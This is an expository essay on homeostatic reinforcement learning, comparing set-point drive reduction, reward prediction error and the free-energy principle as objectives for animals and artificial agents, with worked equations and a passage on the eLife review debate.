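# Homeostasis and its rivals as the objective that animals and artificial agents optimise

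## What it means to say that an agent optimises something

Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists often explain behaviour by naming an objective, a quantity that an animal or a machine acts to increase or reduce. Researchers who study learning usually name reward. An older proposal is homeostasis, the process that keeps bodily conditions such as temperature and blood salt close to particular levels. Theorists have also proposed curiosity, control over the future, reproductive success and the avoidance of surprise. Some of these proposals compete with each other, but others use the word "objective" to answer different questions, so people arguing about them can easily misunderstand each other.

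A thirsty rat finds a water spout, drinks, and goes to the spout sooner the next day. Most people who study learning would say that the rat maximises reward and that water is the reward. This description doesn't explain why water is rewarding, or why the same water is much less rewarding to a rat that has just drunk its fill. Someone building an artificial rat would still have to decide how large a numerical reward to give it when the water arrives.

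### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a rat, roughly where it is and what it can see) and takes an action. The action helps determine the next state, which comes with a single number called the reward. The agent chooses its action in each state using a rule called a policy, and it learns by changing that policy.

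An agent that looked only at the next reward would never walk down a corridor to reach a spout. So the theory has it maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a drink worth 1 counts for 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under its current policy. A corridor that leads to water therefore has a high value even though it gives no reward. Reinforcement learning explains why the corridor is worth entering, but not why the water is worth drinking, because the water's reward is an input to the calculation.

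The agent has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, compares the estimates at two neighbouring time steps:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Here V is the estimated value of a state and δ is the reward prediction error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that a sudden but predictable jump in value means the agent had undervalued the states before it. Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows a step later. At first the light has a value of 0, the juice produces an error of 1, and the light's estimated value rises a little. After many repetitions the light has a value of 1 and the juice produces no error. The light, which still comes without warning, now produces an error of about 0.9. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

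In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported this pattern in macaque midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts that the neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual stimulus predicted the juice, they responded to the stimulus and no longer to the juice, and they fired less when expected juice did not come. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a reward is late, the neurons fire less at the moment it was due and fire a burst when it arrives.

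Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the hypothesis that dopamine signals reward prediction error among the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in two brain regions of rats and found that it also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value for the animal. Dopamine therefore probably signals more than errors in predicting reward.

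However that turns out, these findings are about how animals learn to predict reward, and they would look much the same whatever gave the juice its reward value of 1. The usual experiment also tends not to test what makes juice rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that researchers typically end the session when a monkey working for liquid is no longer thirsty enough to work. This leaves the period when juice stops being rewarding mostly unstudied.

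### The reward paradox

In machine learning, a researcher writes the reward function by hand, for instance by giving a self-driving car credit for arriving quickly and penalties for breaking traffic law. Juechems and Summerfield use the video game Ms. Pac-Man to show how much an animal's position differs. A program that learns the game receives each change in the score directly, as a number, through a channel that carries nothing else. A person who plays it sees the score on the screen along with everything else and has to care about it. Animals are in the person's situation, because nobody awards them points and they have no obvious sense organ for reward. They taste an apple through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox", because the theory treats reward as coming from outside the agent, while an animal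 must compute it internally.

"Paradox" may be too strong a word. By a common convention in reinforcement learning, the environment includes everything that the agent cannot change at will, and that covers most of the agent's own body. The rat's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that monitors bodily needs, then belongs to the environment, so reward does come from outside the agent. Juechems and Summerfield accept that inherited mechanisms signal needs such as hunger and fatigue to dopamine neurons. They find the convention harder to defend for a hamburger, which loses its appeal for someone nervous before an exam and has none for a committed vegetarian. The convention would make the vegetarian's moral conviction part of the external environment, which is odd.

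The boundary between agent and environment can probably be drawn either way, and the choice doesn't matter much. We still have to specify how much reward a body in a given condition assigns to a given sensation. It is true that natural selection built the reward function, but this is similarly incomplete because it explains the function's origin without specifying its content.

The second difficulty Juechems and Summerfield raise is that water stays in an animal's body, so each drink changes the animal and makes the next drink worth less. A learning program, by contrast, does not retain the points it receives in a video game. A reward function for an animal therefore needs the animal's internal state as an input, and the animal must be able to sense that state, which is called interoception.

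### Set points, drives and Hull's theory

Physiologists had an account of internal state long before reinforcement learning existed. In the early twentieth century, the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the way the body keeps its internal condition stable. Human body temperature stays near 37 °C because people sweat when they overheat and shiver when they get cold. The level that regulation tends to restore is called the set point.

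Purely reactive regulation always starts late. Allostasis is regulation that acts on predicted needs before a deviation occurs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated animal that hears a bell before each exposure to cold and learns to shiver at the bell, so that the extra warmth offsets the chill. (Usage varies. The lecture notes *Motivation* (2025) apply the word to any bodily or behavioural change that restores balance.)

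In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull turned regulation into a theory of learning. He defined a need as a departure from the set point, and a drive as what converts that need into behaviour. Whatever reduces the drive is rewarding and strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Water rewards a thirsty rat because it reduces the rat's thirst, and it stops being rewarding once the thirst is gone. Hull's theory directly answers the reward paradox, a term coined decades afterwards, although only later theorists gave the drive a formula.

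Ideas of this kind dominated thinking about reward from 1900 to the 1970s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018). They lost favour partly because experimenters found ways to separate the relief of a need from the experience of eating, and the relief turned out to be a weak reward. In some studies, rats that could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs never learned to do it. In others they learned, but earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would enter the stomach directly, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

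In Berridge's view, perhaps the most compelling evidence against drive theory came from brain stimulation studies in the 1960s. Rats would work to switch on an electric current in certain brain sites, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, so the current was evidently rewarding. But when experimenters gave the rats the same current without requiring them to work for it, the rats began to eat, drink or mate. Drive theorists had expected that a current that increased hunger would be punishing, and that a rewarding current would stop a meal.

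Berridge, who tells this history, is a leading proponent of the view that won, which is that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive. Still, the experiments seem to count against the claim that a falling need is rewarding by itself. They are much less of a problem for the broader idea that reward depends on the body's distance from a set point, and Berridge's theory also gives internal state a large role. Juechems and Summerfield, who want to revive set points, mention that other explanations of the feeding results exist, and concede that liking alone drives some behaviour.

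### Four senses of "objective"

Suppose a dog receives a complete diet intravenously but still eats until it is fat. Whether it is failing to optimise or optimising something other than its energy balance depends on what "optimise" means, and the word could mean at least four things.

- The objective can be what a process of selection favours. For animals this is fitness, or expected reproductive success. For a machine it is whatever measure the designer uses to keep some versions and discard others. The agent itself need not sense or know anything about it.
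- It can be the signal that a learning rule reinforces, the R in the equations above.
- It can be the goal that the agent, once it has learned, represents and pursues. This need not match the signal that did the training. A rat that has found juice after every left turn may now be seeking juice, or seeking that corner of the maze, or just turning left out of habit with no goal at all.
- It can be an as-if description. Here an observer finds a quantity that the behaviour would maximise and makes no claim about what goes on inside. In this sense water runs downhill as if to get as low as it can.

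Different evidence bears on each. If sweetness is the signal that reinforces a rat's behaviour, removing it should change what the rat learns. If the rat pursues juice as a goal, it should change course as soon as it finds out that the juice has moved. An as-if claim only has to fit the behaviour, which makes it the easiest to defend and the least informative. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Objective Functions* (Waddington, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats all talk of agents with goals this way, as a useful fiction. But a reinforcing signal seems to be more than a fiction, because an experimenter can find and block it.

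A rat's taste for sugar shows how much the four can differ in one animal. Selection favours leaving descendants, and a taste for sweet things presumably spread because it led the rat's ancestors to energy, which helped them reproduce. But a rat doesn't learn from a count of its descendants. Something closer to the taste reinforces its behaviour, since hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which is sweet but contains no nourishment. Taste is only part of the signal. In one experiment that Berridge describes, rats would not learn to press a bar for saccharin alone or for nutrients delivered into the stomach alone, but did learn when they received both together.

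What the rat pursues is a separate question. Berridge distinguishes ordinary wanting, which relies on a memory of which action leads to which outcome, from a cue-triggered urge that he writes as "wanting", in quotation marks. A rat that takes the left-hand passage because it remembers sugar there has sugar as its goal. A rat that rushes at a lever because it has come to signal sugar may not have sugar as its goal. Pleasure can also occur without the urge. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment at a sweet taste, yet had no urge to eat. An observer who had only seen the rat choose between larger and smaller amounts of sugar would have equal support for saying that it behaves as if to maximise calories or as if to maximise sweetness.

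### The candidates

Theorists have proposed the following objectives for animals, artificial agents or both, and they don't always mean the same thing by "objective". The objectives can also be combined. For example, Yoshida and colleagues regard homeostatic reward and curiosity as complementary, with curiosity helping an agent explore.

- Homeostasis: an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the internal state closer to its set points, which Juechems and Summerfield extend to learned goals such as becoming a lawyer.
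- Surprise minimisation: the agent acts so that its observations match what its model of the world expects or prefers, an idea that the theory of active inference develops.
- Curiosity: the agent gets reward for learning, or for meeting things that it cannot yet predict.
- Empowerment: the agent seeks states from which its actions can make the most difference to what it senses next.
- Occupancy: the agent spreads its behaviour as widely as it can over the actions and states open to it in the future.
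- Evolutionary fitness: the agent does whatever raises its expected reproductive success.
- Externally supplied reward: the agent maximises a score that a designer or trainer has written for it.

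## How homeostatic reward is computed

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin supplied the formula that Hull's drive lacked. They set it out in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define reward, the signal that a learning rule reinforces, as a fall in drive. They also claim that an animal that learns from this signal will behave as if to keep its body close to its set points. This claim needs a proof, which works only if the animal discounts the future.

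### From internal state to reward

The theory describes the body as a list of numbers, H, with one entry h for each regulated variable, such as blood glucose, temperature or water. Another list, H\*, holds the set points. The drive is a single number that measures how far H lies from H\*:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

D is the m-th root of the sum of the variables' distances from their set points, each raised to the power n. If n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between H and H\*.

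An action produces an outcome K, which lists how much each variable changes. The internal state then becomes H + K, and the reward is the drive before the outcome minus the drive after it:

$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

(The papers disagree about notation. The 2014 paper describes m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, the 2011 paper reverses the condition on the exponents, and Yoshida and colleagues use m for the power. With n as the power and m as the root, the theory needs n > m > 1.)

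With n = 4 and m = 2, and food as the only need, the drive is the square root of the deficit's fourth power, which is the deficit squared. A rat that is 3 units short of food has a drive of 9. One unit of food lowers the drive to 4, giving a reward of 5. For a rat that is 1 unit short, the same food lowers the drive from 1 to 0, giving a reward of 1. For a rat at its set point, it raises the drive from 0 to 1, giving a reward of −1. The same formula makes water more rewarding for a thirsty rat than for one that has just drunk.

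The result replaces R in the equations of reinforcement learning. Since the reward depends on H, the agent's state has to include both its bodily condition and its surroundings. This can make learning much harder. An animal that distinguishes 100 places, ten levels of hunger and ten levels of thirst has 10,000 states to learn about. Keramati and Gutkin think that learning a separate value for each state is nearly impossible in practice, and that a learner would need to exploit the regularities between them.

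The brain seems to store the value of a habitual action without recording which outcome gave it that value. When a hungry animal becomes thirsty, the habit system therefore cannot identify which values should change. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it makes an approximate correction by multiplying all its stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. If the drive rises from 4 to 9, every habit becomes 2.25 times as attractive, including habits that do nothing for thirst.

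An animal also has to estimate K before it has digested anything. Keramati and Gutkin assume that it bases this estimate on taste and other sensory properties.

### What the shape of the drive function implies

The table shows the reward that meals of different sizes give the same rat, which is 3 units short of food.

| Units eaten | Distance from set point | Drive | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
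| 0 | 3 short | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 short | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 short | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 over | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 over | 9 | 0 |

A larger meal gives more reward, as long as it doesn't carry the rat past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each successive portion of food. Rats make more presses for a single portion before they give up when the portions are bigger. They also make more when they are hungrier, which matches the earlier result that a unit of food gives a reward of 5 at a deficit of 3 but only 1 at a deficit of 1.

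Earlier models usually accounted for hunger by multiplying a fixed reward by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation to their formula. The difference is slight for small meals. The approximation gives a reward of 6 for the first unit of food, and the full formula gives 5. For six units, the approximation gives 36, but the full formula gives 0 because the rat ends up as overfed as it had been hungry.

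The table also implies an aversion to risk, because each extra unit adds less than the one before (5, then 3, then 1). Suppose the rat can have one unit for certain, or toss a coin for two units or nothing. The average amount of food is the same, but the certain unit is worth 5 and the coin toss is worth 4 on average. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied, on average, as much energy as the agent used, but one was less predictable. The agent learned to prefer the steadier one. Rare large deviations produce a higher average drive than frequent small ones that add up to the same total. For example, a deviation of 1 unit every day gives an average drive of 1, whereas a deviation of 4 units every fourth day gives an average drive of 4.

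An unmet need also reduces the reward for meeting another. Suppose the rat is 3 units short of both food and water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 12.7. One unit of food reduces this to √(2⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 9.8, so the reward for the food is about 2.9, compared with 5 when the rat wasn't thirsty. Consistent with this, experiments have found that thirst makes animals respond less for food and that a shortage of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

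A little calculus shows where these properties come from. Write d for the food deficit and S for the sum of all the deficits, each raised to the power n. A very small amount of food is worth, per unit, the slope of the drive:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial d} = \frac{n}{m}\, d^{\,n-1}\, S^{\frac{1}{m}-1}$$

If m is greater than 1, the exponent on S is negative, so a deficit in anything else makes S larger and the food less valuable. If food is the only need, the slope simplifies to (n/m)·d^(n/m − 1), which grows with hunger only if n is greater than m. This growth also produces the risk aversion, because a rat becomes less hungry as it eats, so each further unit is worth less. With the Euclidean distance and a single need, a unit of food is worth 1 at any level of hunger, until the rat reaches its set point.

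Yoshida and colleagues add that the theory predicts loss aversion. At a deficit of 3, gaining a unit brings a reward of 5, while losing one brings a penalty of 7. They consider this compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The match seems only partial, because in prospect theory people tend to gamble to avoid a loss, whereas the squared drive makes the agent cautious about losses too. A certain loss of one unit brings a penalty of 7, while a coin toss between losing two units and losing none brings an average penalty of 8. Keramati and Gutkin list this asymmetry between gains and losses among the things their drive function does not explain.

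### Free parameters, units and overshoot

*eLife* initially rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, but accepted a revised version after an appeal. The journal published the reviewers' reports along with Keramati and Gutkin's replies. One reviewer of the first version said he had originated the free energy principle, a theory that organisms minimise surprise. This identifies him as the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

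Friston found it "a little self-evident" that one can apply reinforcement learning to homeostasis. He also objected to the free parameters n, m and γ, which the theorist chooses. Keramati and Gutkin call their theory normative, meaning that it explains behaviour as the best way to achieve some objective, but Friston argued that if the objective contains adjustable numbers, the theory can no longer derive a unique best behaviour. Another reviewer suspected that the quantitative results came from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters" and doubted that anyone could falsify the theory.

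Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had fitted the parameters to the first part of each data set and then used them unchanged to predict the rest. The values differed between data sets partly because the animals did (rats in one case, pigeons in another), and the main patterns survived a wide range of values. They also added a list of testable predictions. In the published paper they suggest that evolution sets n, m and H\*. (They also propose that drive is equivalent to surprise, for a suitable probability distribution over bodily states.)

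This answers part of the complaint, because the direction of each effect depends only on n > m > 1, which many parameter values satisfy. But Keramati and Gutkin chose that condition because it produces the effects of dose, deprivation, competing needs and risk, so finding these effects in animals is weak evidence for the theory. Evolution might explain where the parameters come from, but that suggestion doesn't determine their values.

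The formula also adds deviations in different variables without weighting them. One degree of body temperature counts as much as one unit of blood salt, so the choice of units determines how much each need matters. A modeller applying the theory to a real animal would have to measure how much each need matters, or put explicit weights in the sum.

Another assumption is that too much is as bad as too little. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, point out that a sated agent would not normally work to bring itself back to the edge of hunger. They describe an alternative drive that counts only shortfalls, with a weight for each need. This seems more plausible than the symmetric version for stored fat, but it is clearly wrong for body temperature, because overheating is at least as dangerous as cooling. A realistic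 drive would probably need a different shape for each variable.

### Why maximising reward keeps the drive low

An agent that gets reward for reducing its drive might be expected to do something perverse, such as starving itself in order to enjoy a large meal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it won't. Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and takes the values D₁, D₂ and so on at later steps, until the agent reaches its set point, where the drive is 0. The return is

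$$G = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ enters with a minus sign when the agent arrives at it, and with a plus sign and a factor of γ when the agent leaves it, which comes to −(1 − γ)D₁ altogether. In the same way, D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting the terms gives

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

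The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is less than 1, so maximising the return also minimises the sum in brackets, which is the discounted total of future drive.

Here is the result for two ways of getting from a drive of 4 to the set point, with γ = 0.9.

| Path | Drive at each step | Rewards | Discounted total drive | Return (γ = 0.9) | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
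| Direct | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Detour | 4, 5, 2, 0 | −1, 3, 2 | 6.8 | 3.32 | 4 |

For the direct path, adding up the rewards gives 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the formula gives 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. For the detour, the rewards give −1 + 2.7 + 1.62 = 3.32, and the formula gives 4 − 0.1 × 6.8 = 3.32.

The self-starving rat loses in the same way. If it starts at its set point, lets its drive rise to 9 and then eats, it receives −9 followed by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, for a return of −0.9. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) states more generally that no policy can earn a return greater than the agent's initial drive, so an agent that starts at its set point can do no better than zero. This limit depends on counting growing hunger as negative reward. If a designer rewarded meals without penalising the hunger between them, the agent could increase its return by going hungry.

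Keramati and Gutkin's proof compares only paths that end at the set point. Metoyer gives the identity for an episode that ends anywhere, and it has an additional term:

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

The final drive, D_T, lacks the factor of 1 − γ that shrinks the others. With γ = 0.9, this makes its weight ten times larger, so maximising return and minimising discounted total drive can favour different paths. Suppose an episode lasts two steps and the agent can follow either the drives 4, 0, 2 or the drives 4, 3, 1. The first path has the lower discounted total drive (1.8 against 3.9), but the second has the higher return (2.8 against 2.2). The extra weight on D_T subtracts exactly what the agent would lose if it stayed at that drive for ever after the episode, so an agent in a short episode has a strong reason to finish with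 a low drive.

If life goes on indefinitely and the drive can't grow without limit, discounting shrinks the additional term towards zero and the equivalence holds again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proves this for continuous time. The return equals the current drive minus a positive constant, −ln γ, times the integral of the discounted drive over all future time, and this holds even if the agent never settles at its set point.

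Laurencon and colleagues extended the theory because, in the original, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that had reached its set point could stop doing anything. Real bodies use up food and water all the time. In the extended version, the internal state also drifts by itself, so the agent has to keep acting. This version also discounts by elapsed time, whereas the original discounts by the number of actions, however long each one takes.

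A reviewer of the revised *eLife* manuscript objected that Keramati and Gutkin had not proved that seeking reward is the same as seeking stability, because they had assumed it when they defined reward as a fall in drive. In response, they added the words "Within this framework" to the claim in their abstract.

The reviewer was right, because the algebra works for any function D that is zero at the end of the path, including functions that have nothing to do with the body. If D measured the distance between a rat and the north-east corner of its cage, maximising the return would minimise the discounted distance from that corner. So the proof is not evidence that animals compute drive reduction, or that n and m have particular values. It does show that when an agent is rewarded only for changes in drive, its return depends on its condition along the way as well as at the end. The calculation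 with γ = 1 shows that this is not true without discounting.

### What discounting contributes

Without discounting (γ = 1), the direct path and the detour both have a return of 4, because the intermediate drives cancel and leave only the starting drive minus the final one. The agent would therefore be indifferent between walking straight to its food and nearly dying on the way, provided it finished in the same condition.

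Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a walker who has an hour to get from a drop-off point to a pick-up point on a hillside and wants to be as low as possible along the way. A walker who cares more about the near future goes down at once, spends most of the hour at the bottom and climbs back at the end. They conclude that discounting, which people often regard as impatience, has a physiological purpose, because an animal that didn't discount could not rely on reward to keep it stable.

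One of the first *eLife* reviewers thought that this solved a problem which "only arises in the proposed formalism". If the agent's reward at each step were minus its current drive, instead of the change in drive, it would prefer the direct path even with γ = 1, because the drives after the start add up to 2 on that path and 7 on the detour. The agent needs discounting only because its reward is the change in drive, and undiscounted changes add up to the same total on any path between the same two states. The reviewer added that animals may discount simply because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the suggestion that theirs was the only explanation, although they said that they had found no other formal one.

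Keramati and Gutkin say their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and more slowly later. This is true of the agent's preference for the direct path over the detour, which any steadily declining weights will produce. But the exact equivalence, with the same weights on rewards and on drives, requires each step to multiply the weight by the same γ.

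The other reason is that patience weakens the preference. The direct path's return is 0.48 higher than the detour's with γ = 0.9, but only about 0.05 higher with γ = 0.99. A patient agent still has the right objective, but a learner that has to estimate returns from noisy experience might struggle to detect such a small difference.

Without discounting, the agent has a coherent aim, which is to end up close to the set point by any route. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove a general theorem about turning an objective of this kind into a reward signal. If the objective is to minimise the expected final drive and γ is 1, their method gives Keramati and Gutkin's reward, D(H) − D(H+K).

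### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory had trouble explaining allostasis, because an animal that eats before it is hungry increases its drive in the short run. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, this behaviour can be optimal.

Their main example is an experiment that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. Ethanol lowers body temperature. The experimenters injected rats with it every day after the same distinctive cue, and measured the rats' temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. It fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose significantly above normal. This showed that the rats had learned to produce a warming response to the cue, rather than merely becoming less sensitive to the drug. After several days of the cue without ethanol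 the response weakened, and when the injections resumed, the rats' temperature fell further than it had at the end of training.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that, when the cue appears, either starts a warming response or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later whatever the agent chooses. The reward for each choice is the discounted sum of changes in drive over the following 24 hours. Doing nothing leads to a large temperature deviation, which the warming response reduces, so the agent gradually learns to respond. When the simulated ethanol stops, the response raises the agent's temperature above the set point, as it did in the rats.

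The 2011 paper gives a formula for how strong an early response should be. Suppose an animal hears a signal that the temperature of its body will fall by 2 degrees, and can shiver to warm itself by k degrees beforehand. It is k degrees too warm for one step, 2 − k degrees too cold for the next, and then back to normal. With the squared drive and γ = 0.9, the return is

$$-0.1\,\left[k^2 + 0.9\,(2-k)^2\right]$$

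Doing nothing gives a return of −0.36, and warming up by the full 2 degrees gives −0.40. Warming up by 1 degree gives −0.19, and the best response is slightly less than 1 degree. An animal that discounts only a little should offset about half of the expected fall, because two small deviations are better than one large one. With γ = 1, every response gives a return of 0, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

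Discounting alone doesn't produce this anticipation, though. If the exponents are equal and temperature is the only need, the drive is simply the size of the deviation. The return from warming up by k degrees is then −0.1[k + 0.9(2 − k)], which is −0.18 if the animal does nothing and −0.19 if it warms up by 1 degree, so the best policy is to wait for the cold. Anticipation therefore depends on n being greater than m, and Friston's complaint about free parameters is stronger here than for the simpler effects. The ethanol simulation doesn't test the predicted size of the response, because its agent could choose only between a fixed response and none.

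Another *eLife* reviewer argued that the theory had "reinvented the incentive-salience wheel". Incentive salience is Berridge's cue-triggered "wanting", which can also make an animal respond to a signal when it has no present need. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the mathematical version of that theory multiplies a cue's learned value by a factor that depends on the animal's current internal state. The rat's temperature is still normal when the ethanol cue appears, so on their reading the multiplier gives the rat no reason to start warming itself. In their own theory, the rat learns the value of the warming response itself, including the fall in temperature that it will later prevent.

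Some useful detours aren't responses to cues. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, where the body tolerates a worse temperature for a while because it helps to clear an infection. The detour in the table above, with drives of 4, 5, 2, 0, shows how this can increase the return. Its return is lower than the direct path's, but if the direct path isn't available and the alternative is to stay ill for longer, with drives of 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, the detour has the higher return, 3.32 compared with about 2.92.

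### States with no way back

Fever also shows the weakness of treating the internal state as a space in which the animal can move freely. In the theory, an animal could let its temperature rise from 37 °C to 45 °C and then bring it down again, but discounting makes this unattractive. The *eLife* reviewer who criticised the argument about discounting wrote that a real animal that reaches 45 °C never returns. The body limits which routes through the space are possible, and the formula for D does not include those limits.

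This also creates a problem for learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to visit a state to discover that it is bad, and it cannot learn from a visit that kills it.

In reply, Keramati and Gutkin added a simulation to the paper. An agent starts 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moves one unit up or down at each step. It chooses at random at first, so a long run of moves in the wrong direction is unlikely, and three in a row have a probability of 1 in 8. The agent usually turns back early, and it is less likely to move outwards again from a state where it has already been punished for doing so. Over a million steps, one agent never went further than 40 units from the set point. In a separate run of 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

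Whether this is reassuring depends on the threshold for death. All the agents survive if it is 100 units, but at least one dies if it is 45. The simulation also assumes that the agent can move back as easily as it moved out, which the reviewer had questioned. Another reviewer liked the revised paper but was still unsure that Keramati and Gutkin had dealt with this objection.

The equation for episodes that end away from the set point also implies that the reward penalises death no more than permanent discomfort at the same drive. If an animal dies at a drive of 9 and no reward follows, its return is the same as if it had lived for ever at a drive of 9. Someone using the theory to build an agent might want to add a separate penalty for dying, or choose a drive function that becomes extremely steep near fatal states.

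### Rewards without a set point

The same reviewer called the distance from the set point a "convenient fiction" that corresponds to no biological property. For temperature, Keramati and Gutkin could point to a possible mechanism. The hypothalamus contains neurons that fire faster as the body warms, and others insensitive to temperature. In one long-standing model, the two kinds have opposite effects on the cells that trigger heat loss and heat production, and these effects balance at 37 °C.

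For other variables, such as body weight, some physiologists deny that the body stores a target. They propose a settling point, a level at which opposing processes happen to balance, as a lake's level depends on the streams that feed and drain it. Keramati and Gutkin answer that such a system can be described mathematically as if it had a set point, using a function whose minimum is at the balance point. This may well be true, but it changes the meaning of the theory, because a lake can be described the same way even though nothing rewards it for returning to its level. If the drive is the signal that trains an animal, something in the animal has to compute it.

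Keramati and Gutkin treat the set point as fixed, but suggest that a set point that shifts with experience might help explain drug tolerance and addiction. They also assume that the animal senses its internal state accurately, but think that errors in this sensing could matter in disorders such as anorexia nervosa.

Keramati and Gutkin also restrict the theory to rewards tied to a regulatory system. Company and novelty are rewarding, but it isn't clear what bodily variable they restore, and Keramati and Gutkin call extending the theory to such cases a key challenge. Yoshida and colleagues, who include Gutkin, are more hopeful. They cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus signal an animal's social state to dopamine neurons in much the same way as hunger, and they endorse Juechems and Summerfield's idea that a person's financial goals can act as set points. But one can invent a set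 point for anything an animal pursues, so the explanation would be circular without independent evidence of the variable and its target.

Parents who risk their lives for their young pose a different problem, because they have a set point but act against it. Keramati and Gutkin accept that physiological stability may be only a means to reproduction, and that animals will sacrifice it in some conditions.

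## Minimising surprise

Karl Friston, who reviewed the homeostatic theory for *eLife*, has an alternative theory in which animals stay alive by avoiding surprise and don't need a separate reward signal. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability of a state under a given model, which has little to do with being startled. Under one assumption about probabilities, Keramati and Gutkin's drive is the same quantity as Friston's surprise, so the two theories may be more alike than they sound.

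### Surprise and free energy

A living fish is nearly always in water, and a living person's temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C. If p(s) is the probability of finding an organism of some kind in state s, the surprise of that state is −ln p(s). A state with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) use surprise to state the free-energy principle, which holds that a living system has to keep its states within bounds to go on existing, and that this means keeping its long-term average surprise low.

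So far this is barely more than a description of being alive, and it would fit any animal that survives, however its brain works. Friston's theory adds a mechanism. An animal can't easily calculate how surprising an observation is, because it would have to add up the probability of that observation under every possible cause. It can calculate free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise:

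$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big]$$

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause, and q(s) is the animal's current guess about the cause. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the correct answer given the observation. It is zero when the guess is right and positive otherwise. The animal can't calculate the surprise by itself, but it can calculate the sum of the two terms, because the sum equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o) under the guess, which requires only the guess and the animal's model.

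Perception reduces free energy by improving an animal's guess about its surroundings, and action reduces it by changing what the animal observes. Suppose an animal feels cold. Its model gives a probability of 0.2 to being outdoors, where it feels cold half the time, and 0.8 to being in its nest, where it feels cold 5% of the time. The total probability of feeling cold is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, so the surprise is 1.97. If the animal guesses that the two places are equally likely, its free energy is 2.07. Correcting the guess to 71% for outdoors lowers the free energy to 1.97, the minimum for this observation. But if the animal goes into its nest and feels warm, the new observation has a probability of 0.86 and a surprise of only 0.15.

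### Drive written as surprise

To connect the two theories, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that evolution has left each species with a characteristic probability distribution over bodily states:

$$p(H) = \frac{e^{-D(H)}}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln p(H) = D(H) + \ln Z$$

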